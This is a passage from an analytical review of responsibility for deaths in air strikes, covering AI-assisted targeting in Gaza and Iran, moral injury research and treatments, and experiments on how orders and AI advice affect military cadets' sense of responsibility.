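These cases are well documented because the victims were easy to notice. They were passengers on a scheduled flight, patients of a charity that had won a Nobel prize, and the family of a man with an American employer. The German parliament investigated the 2009 Kunduz strike. Most deaths in air strikes don't get this attention, and the officers who killed those people may never have had to explain themselves.

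The American airstrikes at Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019 suggest how much stays hidden. Aircraft struck in support of allied fighters after the ground commander had received confirmation that no civilians were in the area. Hathaway and Khan quote an analyst who wrote on a secure chat system, "We just dropped on 50 women and children." The unit that had called for the strike then assessed the civilian casualties itself. The public learned of the strike two years later from the New York Times. Central Command said that the strikes had killed sixteen fighters and four civilians, and did not classify another sixty dead as civilians. It called the bombing lawful and any civilian deaths accidental.

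Khan obtained more than 1,300 of the military's confidential assessments of reported civilian casualties, partly by suing the Pentagon. She and Hathaway identify recurring weaknesses in them, including poor video, incomplete strike logs and units that investigated themselves. Because such assessments begin with a report that civilians died, even a large collection of them leaves out strikes that a commander called off because something looked wrong, and careless strikes that happened to kill nobody. Researchers therefore can't use it to work out how often commanders get such decisions wrong, or whether those who made mistakes were less careful than those who didn't.

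Secrecy also affects the famous cases. When the Pentagon first released Fogarty's report, it cut the Vincennes's position in Iranian waters, which was the best reason to doubt the finding that Rogers was prudent. Fogarty also lacked evidence that only Iran could supply, such as the airliner's flight recorder and a list of the dead.

The files provide the weakest evidence on whether commanders felt responsible. When Rogers, Klein and McKenzie spoke, their careers, allies and governments depended on what they said. An inquiry's report cannot establish whether "I take full responsibility" expresses agent-regret or is what a commander says to protect his subordinates or end the questions.

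### Who approves the targets that software proposes?

There are hardly any official findings on the newest cases. The best-known account of Gaza comes from the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, which published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers in April 2024. The Guardian reported on the same testimony. The officers described a system called Lavender that rated Gaza's residents by how likely they were to belong to a militant group, and said it had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war. They alleged that the army knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. One officer said he spent about twenty seconds on each target, mostly checking that it was a man, and described himself as a rubber stamp.

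The Israeli military denied this. It said that it did not use an artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one, that the software was a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts independently examined every target to make sure it met the legal definitions.

The two accounts agree that a person approved the targets but disagree about what the approval amounted to, and outsiders have no logs to check them against. The similar testimony of six officers is serious evidence, though they may have served in the same few units. A general denial from the army doesn't rebut what they say about particular weeks of the war. Software may also not be the main reason approval was quick, if it was quick. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that Israel had loosened its rules at the start of the war so that mid-ranking officers could approve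 strikes that put up to twenty civilians at risk. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said it had kept to the law. An officer with that much latitude can approve a weak target quickly whether a computer or a colleague proposed it.

The evidence about the American campaign against Iran in 2026 is thinner. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation relays press reports, including one by the Washington Post in March, that US forces used Anthropic's AI model Claude inside the Maven Smart System. Maven began as a way to search drone video for objects of interest. The group says it flags possible targets and people decide how to act on them, which makes it a decision-support system. Defence analysts have said it let American forces strike at a pace that people alone could not have sustained.

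Americans for Responsible Innovation also says that targeting errors occurred in the same campaign. On 11 March a group of senators wrote to Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, about civilian casualties in Iran and the bombing of a school. These facts don't establish that the software chose the school. An error in a campaign that used AI may have come from an old map or a bad informant, as errors did before. Americans for Responsible Innovation says only that it remains unclear whether analysts can really assess the software's recommendations and step in. Its caution carries some weight because it is campaigning for legal limits on such systems.

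Fogarty's team compared the Vincennes sailors' memories, second by second, with tapes from the ship's computers and found that the airliner had been climbing when sailors swore it was diving. To judge the approvals in Gaza or Iran, an investigator would need a similar record of what the software proposed, what the officer could see, how long she looked and how often she rejected a proposal.

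## What commanders and crews report afterwards

Veterans in treatment usually have less to lose by being frank than Rogers, Klein or McKenzie did, and some still condemn themselves for killings from decades ago that broke no rule. Clinicians call lasting distress of this kind moral injury. Their research is good evidence that felt responsibility can persist and do harm, but it cannot reliably show whether patients were at fault, because it relies on questionnaires about how they feel, without a way to check those feelings against what happened.

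### Two accounts of moral injury

Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans in Boston, coined the term "moral injury" because he thought post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) did not explain what was wrong with his patients. He traced their condition to a betrayal of "what's right" by someone in legitimate authority when the stakes were high. Alexander quotes him as writing in 2014 that moral injury wrecks veterans' lives and that pure PTSD rarely does.

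In 2009 the psychologist Brett Litz and his colleagues shifted attention from leaders to the soldier's conscience. They wrote that moral injury comes from doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that "transgress deeply held moral beliefs and expectations". *Moral injury research at a crossroads* describes this as a shift from a social account of moral injury to an account of damage inside a person's mind.

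In Shay's account, a commander is mainly someone who might injure others, for example by lying to soldiers about a mission she sends them on, while in Litz's she can be injured herself. The commander in the cellar strike fits Litz's account better, since nobody betrayed her. But if she later learned that headquarters had known families were sheltering in cellars and had not told her, she would fit Shay's as well, and she might blame herself less.

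*Moral trauma, moral distress, moral injury, and moral injury disorder* (VanderWeele, Wortham et al., 2025) proposes a wider definition, which covers any persistent distress from an experience that threatens someone's sense of right and wrong, or their belief that they, other people or institutions are good. Nobody needs to have done wrong, and a dilemma with no right answer can be enough. The definition would include the commander who broke her promise to the informer, whether or not Walzer is right that she has dirty hands.

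Moral injury overlaps with PTSD but is not the same. VanderWeele and colleagues point out that a PTSD diagnosis requires the patient to keep re-experiencing the event and to avoid reminders of it, and that fear is a major part of the condition. A person with moral injury may have none of these symptoms, but her distress must concern something she judges in moral terms. Guilt and bleak beliefs about oneself can occur in both, and one event can cause both. *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury* (Litz, Plouffe and colleagues, 2022) gives drone strikes as an example of an event that can morally injure someone whose own life is not in danger.

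The American Psychiatric Association added moral problems to an existing category for religious and spiritual ones in the September 2025 update of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, according to the Human Flourishing Program (2025), a Harvard group that had worked for the change. The group announced that the manual now "recognizes moral injury", which is a slight overstatement. The new wording covers experiences that disrupt a person's understanding of right and wrong or sense of goodness. It appears in a section on problems that may need a clinician's attention but, in the manual's words, "are not mental disorders".

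That seems the right place for the commander in the cellar strike, because a clinician can record that nine deaths trouble her without declaring her ill. VanderWeele and colleagues also suggest there might be a "moral injury disorder", in which the distress impairs someone's life out of proportion to cultural or religious norms. But it is hard to see what norm a clinician would use to decide how long someone should be troubled by killing nine people.

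### Why a score doesn't reveal fault

VanderWeele and colleagues cite a review that found 22 different measures of moral injury, or of the events that may cause it, in military research alone. *Negative Posttrauma Cognitions Mediate the Association Between Morally Injurious Events* describes the Moral Injury Events Scale, on which respondents rate nine statements from 1 to 6. The newer Moral Injury Outcome Scale has 14 statements about how people have felt since their worst such event. Litz and colleagues developed it from interviews with 148 service members, veterans, clinicians and chaplains in five countries. Scores run from 0 to 56, and *Association of potential morally injurious events, moral injury and somatic symptoms* notes that there is no threshold above which a person counts as a case.

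A third questionnaire, the Killing Cognition Scale, concerns killing in particular. Burkman, Gloria and colleagues (2022), in *Treatment for Moral Injury*, explain that its statements came from focus groups with veterans of wars from the Second World War onwards. A blameless person could sincerely agree with statements from any of these scales:

| Statement | Where it comes from | Someone who might agree without being at fault |
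|---|---|---|
| "I acted in ways that violated my own moral code or values" | Moral Injury Events Scale | A medic who believes all killing is wrong and shot a man who was about to kill her patient |
| "I blame myself" | Moral Injury Outcome Scale | The commander in the cellar strike |
| "I was responsible for an unjustified killing" | Killing Cognition Scale | An officer who learns that a house was only a home, although every report he could have obtained called it a command post |
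| "I feel what happened to me was somehow my own fault" | VanderWeele and colleagues' proposed items for victims | A soldier whom a colleague assaulted |

VanderWeele and colleagues include the last statement as a symptom because they expect people to blame themselves for things that others did to them. People can also fail to blame themselves when they are at fault. A commander who skips the last check and blames nine deaths on bad luck could score zero on the Outcome Scale. To find out whether a commander was at fault, a researcher would have to compare the answers with strike logs or an inquiry's findings.

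The scales have other weaknesses. The Events Scale is supposed to measure what people have been through, but one of its statements begins "I am troubled by". Someone who saw the same thing and was not troubled would appear to have had less exposure. Any link between this scale and later distress is therefore partly due to the scale itself measuring distress. The Outcome Scale's developers removed the typical symptoms of PTSD and depression from their interview material before they wrote the statements. In 2022 they were still planning the study to test whether its scores distinguish moral injury from those conditions.

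### After killing

*Development of a Group Psychotherapy for Combat Veterans With Moral Injury* estimates that 40 to 60 per cent of American combat infantry in Iraq and Afghanistan reported killing enemy fighters, and that 10 to 30 per cent reported killing noncombatants. As far as anyone knows, few of these killings were crimes. *From active duty to activism*, which is about Israeli veterans, likewise says that most of the acts behind moral injury are ethically permissible killings, such as killings in self-defence.

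Burkman and colleagues report that veterans who killed were more likely to have PTSD, drink heavily, be at risk of suicide and struggle in daily life, even after adjusting for how much combat they had seen. In one of the larger studies, published in 2010, Shira Maguen and her colleagues analysed the answers of 2,797 American soldiers back from Iraq. Forty per cent said they had killed or been responsible for killing. Killing predicted PTSD symptoms, alcohol abuse, anger and relationship problems after the researchers controlled for combat exposure. This control matters because people who kill have usually also been shot at and lost friends, but it is probably imperfect, since a checklist of combat experiences cannot record how bad each one was.

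Morally injurious events appear to have modest effects when researchers pool many studies. In 2018 Victoria Williamson, Sharon Stevelink and Neil Greenberg combined thirteen studies of such events at work, many of them military. The events accounted for 9.4 per cent of the variation in PTSD symptoms, 5.2 per cent in depression and 2.0 per cent in suicidality. Litz and colleagues describe the field's samples as typically small and recruited for convenience, and the effects it finds as generally very small and of doubtful replicability.

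So killing someone does not usually ruin the life of the person who did it, but averages like these cannot show how badly it affects the minority who suffer most, or whether killing a civilian by accident is worse to live with than shooting an armed enemy. One would expect it to be worse, and the philosophers' examples all have innocent victims, but some veterans evidently also feel they must answer for people they had every right to kill. One of the Killing Cognition Scale statements that Burkman and colleagues list is about seeing the dead person's humanity and wishing for a different outcome, which applies just as well to a soldier who searched a dead fighter's pockets and found photographs of his children.

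### Drone crews

Drone crews kill without being in danger, which makes them a useful test of whether fear causes most of the distress after combat. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables to the presence of stress*, a study of Israeli operators, describes them as psychologically in the middle of the fighting even though they are physically far from it. They see dead bodies on their screens, sometimes several times during their service.

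In the best-known comparison, from 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber examined US Air Force medical records from 2003 to 2011 for 709 drone pilots and 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan. They counted new mental health diagnoses and counselling for problems such as marital trouble. Drone pilots had 25.0 of these per thousand person-years, and the other pilots had 15.9. After adjusting for age, time in service, number of deployments and earlier mental health problems, the drone pilots' rate was 1.1 times that of the other pilots, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.9 to 1.5. That range includes both no difference and a rate 50 per cent higher.

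The finding counts against the idea that killing by remote control is like playing a video game. But drone crews also worked long shifts and went home to their families after each one, which can strain even people who never fire a missile. Pilots of both kinds have reason to hide their symptoms, since a diagnosis can ground them. A record of marriage counselling also doesn't show that a pilot feels responsible for anyone's death.

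*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields*, a 2026 review, concludes that PTSD is at least as common among drone operators as among some combat troops, and that many operators suffer moral injury because they know about the civilians they have killed. It cites a large study of US Army operators in which 8.2 per cent developed PTSD within 24 months, but gives no confidence interval. The comparison with "some" combat troops also depends heavily on which troops one chooses. The review may be right that knowing about civilian deaths causes moral injury, but a count of PTSD diagnoses can't establish that.

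### From crews to commanders

These studies are mostly about people who pulled triggers, flew aircraft or watched screens, though some could include officers who only gave orders. For example, the latest trial of a treatment for veterans who have killed also admitted people who felt responsible for others' deaths. Angelo (2026) reports in *Treating Moral Injury* that they included medics who had failed to save someone. But the published results are for the whole group, so they don't show whether giving an order is easier or harder to live with than carrying it out.

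Testimony from those who gave the orders is difficult to interpret. Harry Truman, who authorised the atomic bombings of Japan, liked to say in later life that he had lost no sleep over it. But on 10 August 1945, the day after the second bomb, his commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, wrote in his diary that Truman had ordered a halt to the atomic bombing. According to Wallace, Truman told the cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible and that he didn't like killing "all those kids". The legality of the bombings is disputed, so Truman is not an example of responsibility after clearly lawful killing, but his case is a reason to doubt leaders who say in public that they felt nothing.

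Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who led the UN peacekeepers in Rwanda during the 1994 genocide, has been far more open. He left the army in 2000 with PTSD and has spoken about trying to kill himself. In his 2003 memoir he asked how much his inexperience contributed to his failure to persuade governments to help. His case differs from that of a commander who approved a strike, because he is tormented by deaths he could not prevent with the few troops he had.

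Findings about crews may not apply to commanders, who seem likely to suffer less. A commander may see only a blurred video and a casualty estimate of two, and so have fewer disturbing images to remember. She may approve dozens of strikes and remember none of the victims individually. Officers who cannot bear such decisions may also leave before they reach a rank that requires them.

On the other hand, an aircrew can tell themselves that somebody else chose the target, and the commander can't. Soldiers can also explain why they killed by pointing to their training and the pressure of their unit, but the commander was responsible for much of both. Alexander argues plausibly that a commander carries a moral burden for what her Marines do, but he offers this as theory and has no data on how many commanders feel it. I would not predict from the crew studies whether the commander in the cellar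 strike will be better or worse off than her pilots.

### Should a clinician argue with guilt?

Suppose the commander tells a therapist, "I killed that family." In cognitive processing therapy, a standard treatment for PTSD, the therapist would help her examine that belief by asking what she knew at the time, whether she could have known about the cellar, and whether she would blame another officer who had done the same. The aim is to correct a mistaken belief about her responsibility and so relieve her guilt.

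Litz and his colleagues developed a treatment called adaptive disclosure because they thought this was the wrong response to many moral injuries. In *A Controlled Trial of Adaptive Disclosure–Enhanced to Improve Functioning* (2024), Litz, Yeterian and colleagues call the standard approach "yes–but" and their own "yes–and". The therapist first accepts that the patient holds herself responsible and gives her time to say so. The patient then confesses to an imagined figure she respects and who cares about her, such as a grandparent, and speaks that person's reply aloud. The reply often includes dismay at what she did and advice to make amends and go on living well.

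Impact of Killing, a ten-session treatment that Burkman and colleagues describe, combines both methods. Therapists challenge some beliefs, such as "I deserve to suffer for killing", but leave others unchallenged because the guilt may be appropriate. Patients then write a letter to someone they killed, saying what they did wrong and asking for forgiveness. Finally, they plan how to make amends, which may include volunteering, holding a commemorative ritual or, if they cannot reach the people they harmed, trying to live in a way that honours them.

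There is reasonable evidence that the standard approach helps. *Moral Injury, Chaplaincy and Mental Health Provider Approaches to Treatment* summarises a study of 161 veterans and serving personnel who had three weeks of intensive cognitive processing therapy. Their PTSD and depression improved greatly, and by the same amount whether or not they had a history of moral injury. However, the study had no control group, and participants also had yoga, mindfulness and other help. *Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* also links standard therapies to reductions in guilt and shame. But Burkman and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which 60 to 72 per cent of combat veterans still had PTSD after such treatment.

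The newer treatments have done somewhat better than present-centred therapy, which helps patients solve current problems without addressing the past. In Litz and colleagues' trial of 174 veterans, adaptive disclosure had a small advantage in daily functioning (d = 0.15, where d is the difference between groups in standard deviations) and a larger one in PTSD severity (d = 0.39). Both advantages had disappeared three months later, and fewer than half of participants completed the six-month assessment.

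*Psychotherapy for Impact of Killing During War* (Maguen, Gloria and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 100 veterans. Those who received the Impact of Killing treatment improved more on one of the two main measures of functioning (d = −0.51, P = .02; negative values mean less disability), but not on the other. Their PTSD and moral injury symptoms also improved more, and Angelo reports that the PTSD gains remained at six months. These results are encouraging, although some of the researchers who ran the trial had also developed the treatment.

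Neither trial shows that acknowledging guilt works better than correcting it, because present-centred therapy does neither. A more relevant trial compared an earlier version of adaptive disclosure with cognitive processing therapy in serving marines and sailors, and found the earlier version no less effective. *Moral injury prevention and intervention* cites a review of work up to 2022 that found it very uncertain which treatment is best, because so many of the studies were weak. On present evidence, a clinician could defend either approach.

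The choice therefore depends partly on what is true, which can't be determined from symptom scores. If the commander says "I should have known they were there", she is mistaken, and it is kind of a therapist to go through the evidence with her. But it would be odd to try to talk her out of saying "I gave the order that killed them", because she did. The therapist usually has only the patient's account, and a commander who skipped the last check might describe the strike in the same way. If a therapist helped him feel better about it, his treatment would count as a success in any of these trials.

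The letter to the dead also fits some patients better than others. A soldier who shot a prisoner has a wrong to confess. The commander in the cellar strike would have to confess to a wrong she did not commit, or else write a different letter explaining to the family how she decided and what she has done since, which is roughly the answer she owes the surviving relatives. The exercise also lets her imagine a second party who can release her. Sussman's ritual of apology needs a second party, and in war there is often no such person.

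The trials do not show whether actually answering to the relatives would protect a commander from moral injury. Burkman and colleagues do not intend patients to send their letters, and telling others about a killing is not a goal of the treatment. Some veterans in a pilot study of 33 people apologised to former partners or travelled back to Vietnam, but the researchers report these only as anecdotes.

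Handling moral suffering in a clinic can also hide its causes from the organisation. *Moral orienting systems*, a 2026 paper, warns against treating such suffering as one person's pathology when it may be a sound response to organisational failures. If five officers from the same headquarters each see a therapist about families who died in cellars, the most likely problem is how that headquarters checks cellars. But because their sessions are confidential, the people who could change the procedure may never hear about it.

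## Experiments on how responsible people feel

Experimenters know what happened in their laboratories, whereas therapists seldom know what really happened in a strike. Experimenters can also change one thing at a time, such as who chooses, who presses the button, or whether a machine gives advice. However, the harm in their experiments has to be mild or imaginary. Several of the main studies come from one network of researchers in Belgium, and most of the military participants are officer cadets in their late teens or twenties.

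### Ratings and time estimates

The obvious way to measure felt responsibility is to ask participants to rate it after a task, often as a percentage. These ratings are easy to understand but also easy to distort, because participants who have just given a stranger electric shocks know which answer would make them look decent. The question is also vague. A soldier who says he felt 40 per cent responsible for obeying an order may mean that the act felt only partly his, that he deserved less than half the blame, or simply that someone else had in fact made the decision.

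To get a measure that people could less easily distort, psychologists turned to an interval-estimation task. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later and estimates the gap in milliseconds. People tend to judge the gap as shorter when they pressed the key voluntarily than when something else moved their finger, such as a magnetic pulse to the brain. Researchers call this effect intentional binding and take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. For example, if the real gap is 500 milliseconds and someone estimates 430 after choosing freely but 480 after obeying an order, researchers would infer that the person felt less like the author of the act when obeying.

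Critics doubt that the method measures the sense of agency. In 2019 Keisuke Suzuki and his colleagues had people keep still and watch a virtual hand press a button. The participants underestimated the interval before the tone by as much as when they pressed a button themselves. Suzuki's team concluded that people underestimate the interval because they perceive a cause together with its effect, whoever the cause is. Defenders can reply that estimates also change in experiments where the physical events are identical and only the participant's freedom to choose differs. That is a good answer to Suzuki, but it doesn't show that the sense of agency changed, because people under orders might just pay less attention to the tone.

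Even if the method measures agency, agency differs from felt responsibility. Williams's lorry driver may think that he must answer for the child's death even if he does not feel that it was his doing.

### Giving and taking orders

In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) tested groups of three young women who took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent pressed one key to give the victim a real, painful electric shock and earn five cents, or another key to give no shock and earn nothing. In one condition, the agent chose and the commander only watched. In the other, the commander stood beside the agent and told her which key to press, and both of them earned five cents for each shock. All the participants had consented and knew that they would also have to be the victim.

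The women acting as commanders rated themselves 81.5 per cent responsible on average, even though someone else pressed the button. This was not significantly less than the 89 per cent that agents reported when they chose for themselves. Agents who obeyed orders reported 41 per cent.

The interval estimates did not match the commanders' high ratings. Agents judged the gap to be 437 milliseconds when they chose freely and 487 when they obeyed. Commanders judged it to be 477 when they gave the orders and 475 when they merely watched. By this measure, commanders felt no more agency when giving orders than when watching. Caspar and colleagues call this a "socially pessimistic" result, because the order weakened the sense of agency in the person who obeyed without strengthening it in the person who commanded. They suggest that commanders gave high ratings because they knew they ought to feel responsible.

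It is just as possible that the ratings were sincere and the timing was irrelevant. The commanders were estimating the gap between someone else's keypress and a tone. It isn't obvious that feeling responsible for an order should make that gap seem shorter.

A second experiment dealt with part of this problem by giving the commander a key of her own, which sent the order to the agent's screen. She now judged the time from her own keypress to the tone. Her estimates still did not differ between conditions, but the ratings differed a great deal:

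| What happened to the commander's order | Commander's rating | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The agent had to obey it | 90% | 37% |
| A computer showed the agent a random order instead, and she had to obey that | 64% | 36% |
| The agent could ignore it | 42% | 83% |

The random orders are the closest these experiments come to an unpredictable weapon. The commander pressed a key to start the process, but she knew that her choice of key did not affect whether the victim got a shock. She still felt more responsible than when another person could overrule her. Starting something harmful seems to be enough to make people feel quite responsible, even when they cannot control it.

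She also felt less responsible than when the agent had to carry out her actual choice, and the agent did not feel more responsible. The two average ratings add up to 127 and 125 per cent when a person decided, and to 100 per cent when the computer did. Such ratings need not add up to any particular figure, so I would not give this much weight. But it looks like a small responsibility gap in people's feelings, since the commander felt less responsible and nobody else felt more so.

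People's feelings did not reliably predict their behaviour. In the first experiment, participants ordered slightly more shocks as commanders (31.6 out of 60) than they gave as free agents (29.2). This fits Stanley Milgram's finding that obedience rose from 65 to 92.5 per cent when participants watched someone else carry out the punishment. In the second experiment, however, commanders ordered fewer shocks (31.3) than free agents gave (36.3), which Caspar and colleagues had not predicted. They attribute this to victims in the second experiment being unable to tell who had made the decision, so an agent who wanted the money could hide behind the commander. If they are right, people's willingness to cause harm depends partly on whether victims can find out who decided.

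An exploratory analysis also found that participants who felt less agency in the commander's role tended to score higher on a psychopathy questionnaire, mainly for impulsiveness rather than callousness. The study had fewer than forty participants, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to choose officers.

A real chain of command includes intermediaries, such as a staff officer who passes on an order she did not choose. *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar and colleagues, 2022) added this role and had either a person or a robot deliver the shocks. Interval estimates did not differ between commanders and intermediaries, whether a person or a robot delivered the shocks. In brain scans, regions associated with empathy responded less to the victim's pain in both roles than when participants gave the shock themselves. These measures thus seem to depend more on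 distance from the act than on having made the decision, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to track responsibility. The experiment also provides little evidence about autonomous weapons, because the robot only followed orders and did not select a victim.

### Training and rank

Armies could in principle train people to feel that what they do under orders is their own action. *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020) compared groups with different military experience in a similar shock task, in which an experimenter gave the orders.

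The first experiment compared 39 civilian students with 38 junior officer cadets. The civilians gave shorter estimates when they chose freely than when they obeyed, as people usually do. The cadets gave much the same estimates in both conditions, but theirs were longer than the civilians' even when they chose freely, so the similarity did not come from keeping their sense of agency under orders. A few years in a hierarchy may have made every act feel a little like obeying. The results were the same whether a ranked officer or a civilian gave the orders.

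A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. Only the senior cadets showed the civilian pattern. The researchers also recorded the brain's early electrical response to the tone, which they treat as a sign of how fully a person processes the outcome of an act. Junior cadets had a weaker response when they followed orders than when they chose for themselves, while senior cadets had about the same response in both cases.

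Caspar and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the accountability that comes with an officer's role. The rival explanation is that cadets with little sense of agency drop out. To test this, the researchers compared junior cadets who later left with those who stayed. The ones who stayed had the weaker sense of agency, the opposite of what that explanation predicts.

That check is useful, but the evidence that training has an effect is still thin. The study compared different people at one time rather than following the same people through the academy. When participants chose freely, senior cadets' estimates differed significantly from privates' but not from junior cadets' (p = .078). Privates differ from senior cadets in many ways besides officer training. Senior cadets have also learned about command but have little experience of it.

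Tricoche, Rovai and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience*, studied refusal instead of obedience. They put 53 Belgian officer cadets in a brain scanner and compared them with 56 civilians from an earlier study. A recorded voice told each participant to shock a victim in two-thirds of the trials, and a live video showed the victim's hand. The victim was secretly working with the researchers, and the current made her hand twitch without hurting her. Participants could refuse, but they earned five cents for each shock they sent.

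Cadets refused harmful orders less often than civilians did, and they behaved more alike, with fewer people refusing almost every order. When cadets refused, their time estimates implied a weaker sense of agency than civilians' estimates did. The cadets who refused most gave moral and educational reasons, and felt more guilt and sadness. These feelings came before or during a decision to spare someone, unlike the lasting guilt that clinicians treat.

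The scans showed that cadets relied more on the right temporo-parietal junction and anterior insula when refusing, and civilians more on the left temporo-parietal junction and part of the prefrontal cortex. Tricoche and colleagues infer that cadets tended to share the victim's feelings, while civilians tended to reason about them. This inference is rather speculative, since each of these regions is active in many different tasks.

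A more basic problem is that the experimenter had told everyone they did not have to obey. The researchers added this because nobody disobeyed in their pilot studies. It makes refusing more like declining a suggestion than defying an officer. Also, civilians kept their money, but the cadets could not accept extra pay, so theirs went to a charity of their choice. When a cadet spared the victim, the charity received five cents less. That may explain a little of the difference in refusals, though probably not much.

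### When a machine gives advice

A machine that advises a commander could affect both what she decides and how responsible she feels. Automation bias can lead her to follow the machine when it is wrong, which is an error of commission, or to fail to act because it raised no alarm, which is an error of omission. The engineer Mary Cummings used the term "moral buffering" for the way people may use a machine to distance themselves from a decision, so that they feel less to blame. An officer can show automation bias without moral buffering if she trusts a bad recommendation but blames herself entirely. She can also decide correctly and still take comfort because the software recommended the same thing.

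*Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prevel and colleagues, 2023) measured both effects in a pilot study of 31 Belgian cadets who played drone operators. Each cadet saw a grid with groups of allied soldiers and sometimes an enemy. Five allies would die if he left an enemy alone, but attacking might kill allies nearby. In one kind of trial, twenty allies each had a 30 per cent chance of dying in an attack, so attacking would kill six on average, one more than would die if he held fire. In the simplest condition, the computer only marked the danger area. In another, it also showed the risk on a coloured scale. In a third, it recommended the choice with the lower expected losses.

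After each block of trials, cadets rated their responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. The average was 84 with the simplest display, 72 with the risk scale and 59 with the recommendation. The last two figures did not differ significantly, but both were clearly lower than the first. The interval estimates did not change with the level of help.

The drop from 84 to 72 interests me most. The risk scale showed cadets something they could have worked out for themselves, and it made no recommendation. If the result holds up, a decision-support system could make officers feel less responsible even if it is designed to leave every judgement to them.

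It is less clear that the lower ratings are a bad thing. The machine's recommendations in the pilot were arithmetically correct, so cadets who relied on them were not being careless, and one can reasonably say that an adviser who does the calculations shares in the decision. Lower ratings show buffering only if people use the machine to feel less to blame than they should, but there is no correct rating out of 100 to compare theirs with.

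In a later study by the same group, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), cadets worked without AI support, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative one. Their decisions in the morally difficult trials shifted with the advice they received. They rated themselves less responsible with either AI than with none, and no more responsible with the conservative AI than with the aggressive one.

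In the 2025 study, the interval estimates implied a stronger sense of agency in morally difficult trials than in easy ones, whereas in the pilot they had implied a weaker one. The two experiments used similar tasks and similar participants, so this reversal is a good reason not to rely on interval estimates until someone can explain it.

There is better evidence of buffering among civilians, at least where money is at stake. In *Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI*, people decided how much money to give someone else and could involve an AI in the decision. Those who involved the AI gave significantly less. More prosocial participants involved it more often, perhaps because they had more guilt to avoid, so the lower giving can't be explained by selfish people being likelier to use the AI. People who held the AI more responsible were also more likely to involve it.

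Cheating seems to work similarly. Holistic News' *AI Teaches Us to Cheat. Scientists Discover a Disturbing Mechanism* describes 13 experiments with more than 8,000 people, published in *Nature* in 2025. Participants cheated much more when they could delegate the act to an AI, especially when they could state a goal without saying how to reach it. A commander who gives a weapon a target profile and an area also states a goal. But participants stood to gain from the cheating they delegated, while a commander usually gains nothing personally from a civilian's death.

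### Do cadets follow the machine?

Critics of decision-support systems often assume that soldiers will defer to the systems. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, tested this with 81 trainee officers in Australia. Each trainee watched twelve short video clips, playing the operator of a remote gun protecting a patrol. Someone approached carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee had to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those produced by image-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong.

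The labels had no detectable effect, and cadets did about equally well with correct labels, incorrect labels and no labels. In one series of clips, they did much worse when the person held a camera than when the person held a rifle. A mistake in the camera clips meant shooting someone who posed no threat. A correct label ought to prevent that mistake, so it is not clear that cadets were right to ignore the software.

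Dobos and colleagues think the cadets trusted what they saw for themselves. They also point out that they had warned everyone that the labels might be wrong, which probably encouraged people to disregard the labels. With 81 participants, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect. The study shows that a person near a machine doesn't automatically defer to it, but the researchers did not report how responsible the cadets felt.

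The largest military experiment also found less deference than many people fear. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 US Army cadets at West Point with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the advice was correct and how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested.

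Cadets changed their answer to match wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 per cent of the easier trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. The cadets were better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice questions right against the public's 52 per cent, and people who know the answer have less reason to take advice. But the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. Among only the trials with wrong advice, their model predicts that 8.3 per cent of cadets' answers and 18.2 per cent of the public's would follow it.

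The cadets also seemed to consider how well an adviser had been tested. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in training, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human. Kahn and colleagues credit West Point's training but acknowledge they cannot prove this. They collected the public's answers in 2022 and the cadets' in 2025, and the cadets had used AI much more by then.

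The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in roughly 45 per cent of trials, and calls this algorithm aversion. I doubt the figure measures that. The analysis covers 516 of the cadets' easier trials, nearly all of those in which they got any AI advice, so it seems to include many in which the cadet's first answer was right, the AI's advice matched it, and there was nothing to change. The figures for following wrong advice do not have this problem, because someone who switches to a wrong answer must have started with the right one.

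Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes incident as a real case of algorithm aversion, arguing that Aegis had correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. The official investigation supports only the weaker claim that the crew overlooked good altitude data.

*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) gave cadets time to get used to their adviser, which neither earlier experiment did. For three months, 62 American cadets worked in a simulated command centre with either a humanoid robot or a human assistant. They then faced an imaginary war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians'. Sacrificing every soldier would lead to about six million deaths in total, and sacrificing every civilian to about four million. After the cadets chose, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and later gave the opposite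 advice, to protect civilians.

Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their choice after the first message. The proportion was almost identical for the robot (20 of 41) and the human (10 of 21). After the second message, 28 of those 30 changed again. By the end, about a third of all the cadets were more protective of civilians than at the start, and only one was less protective.

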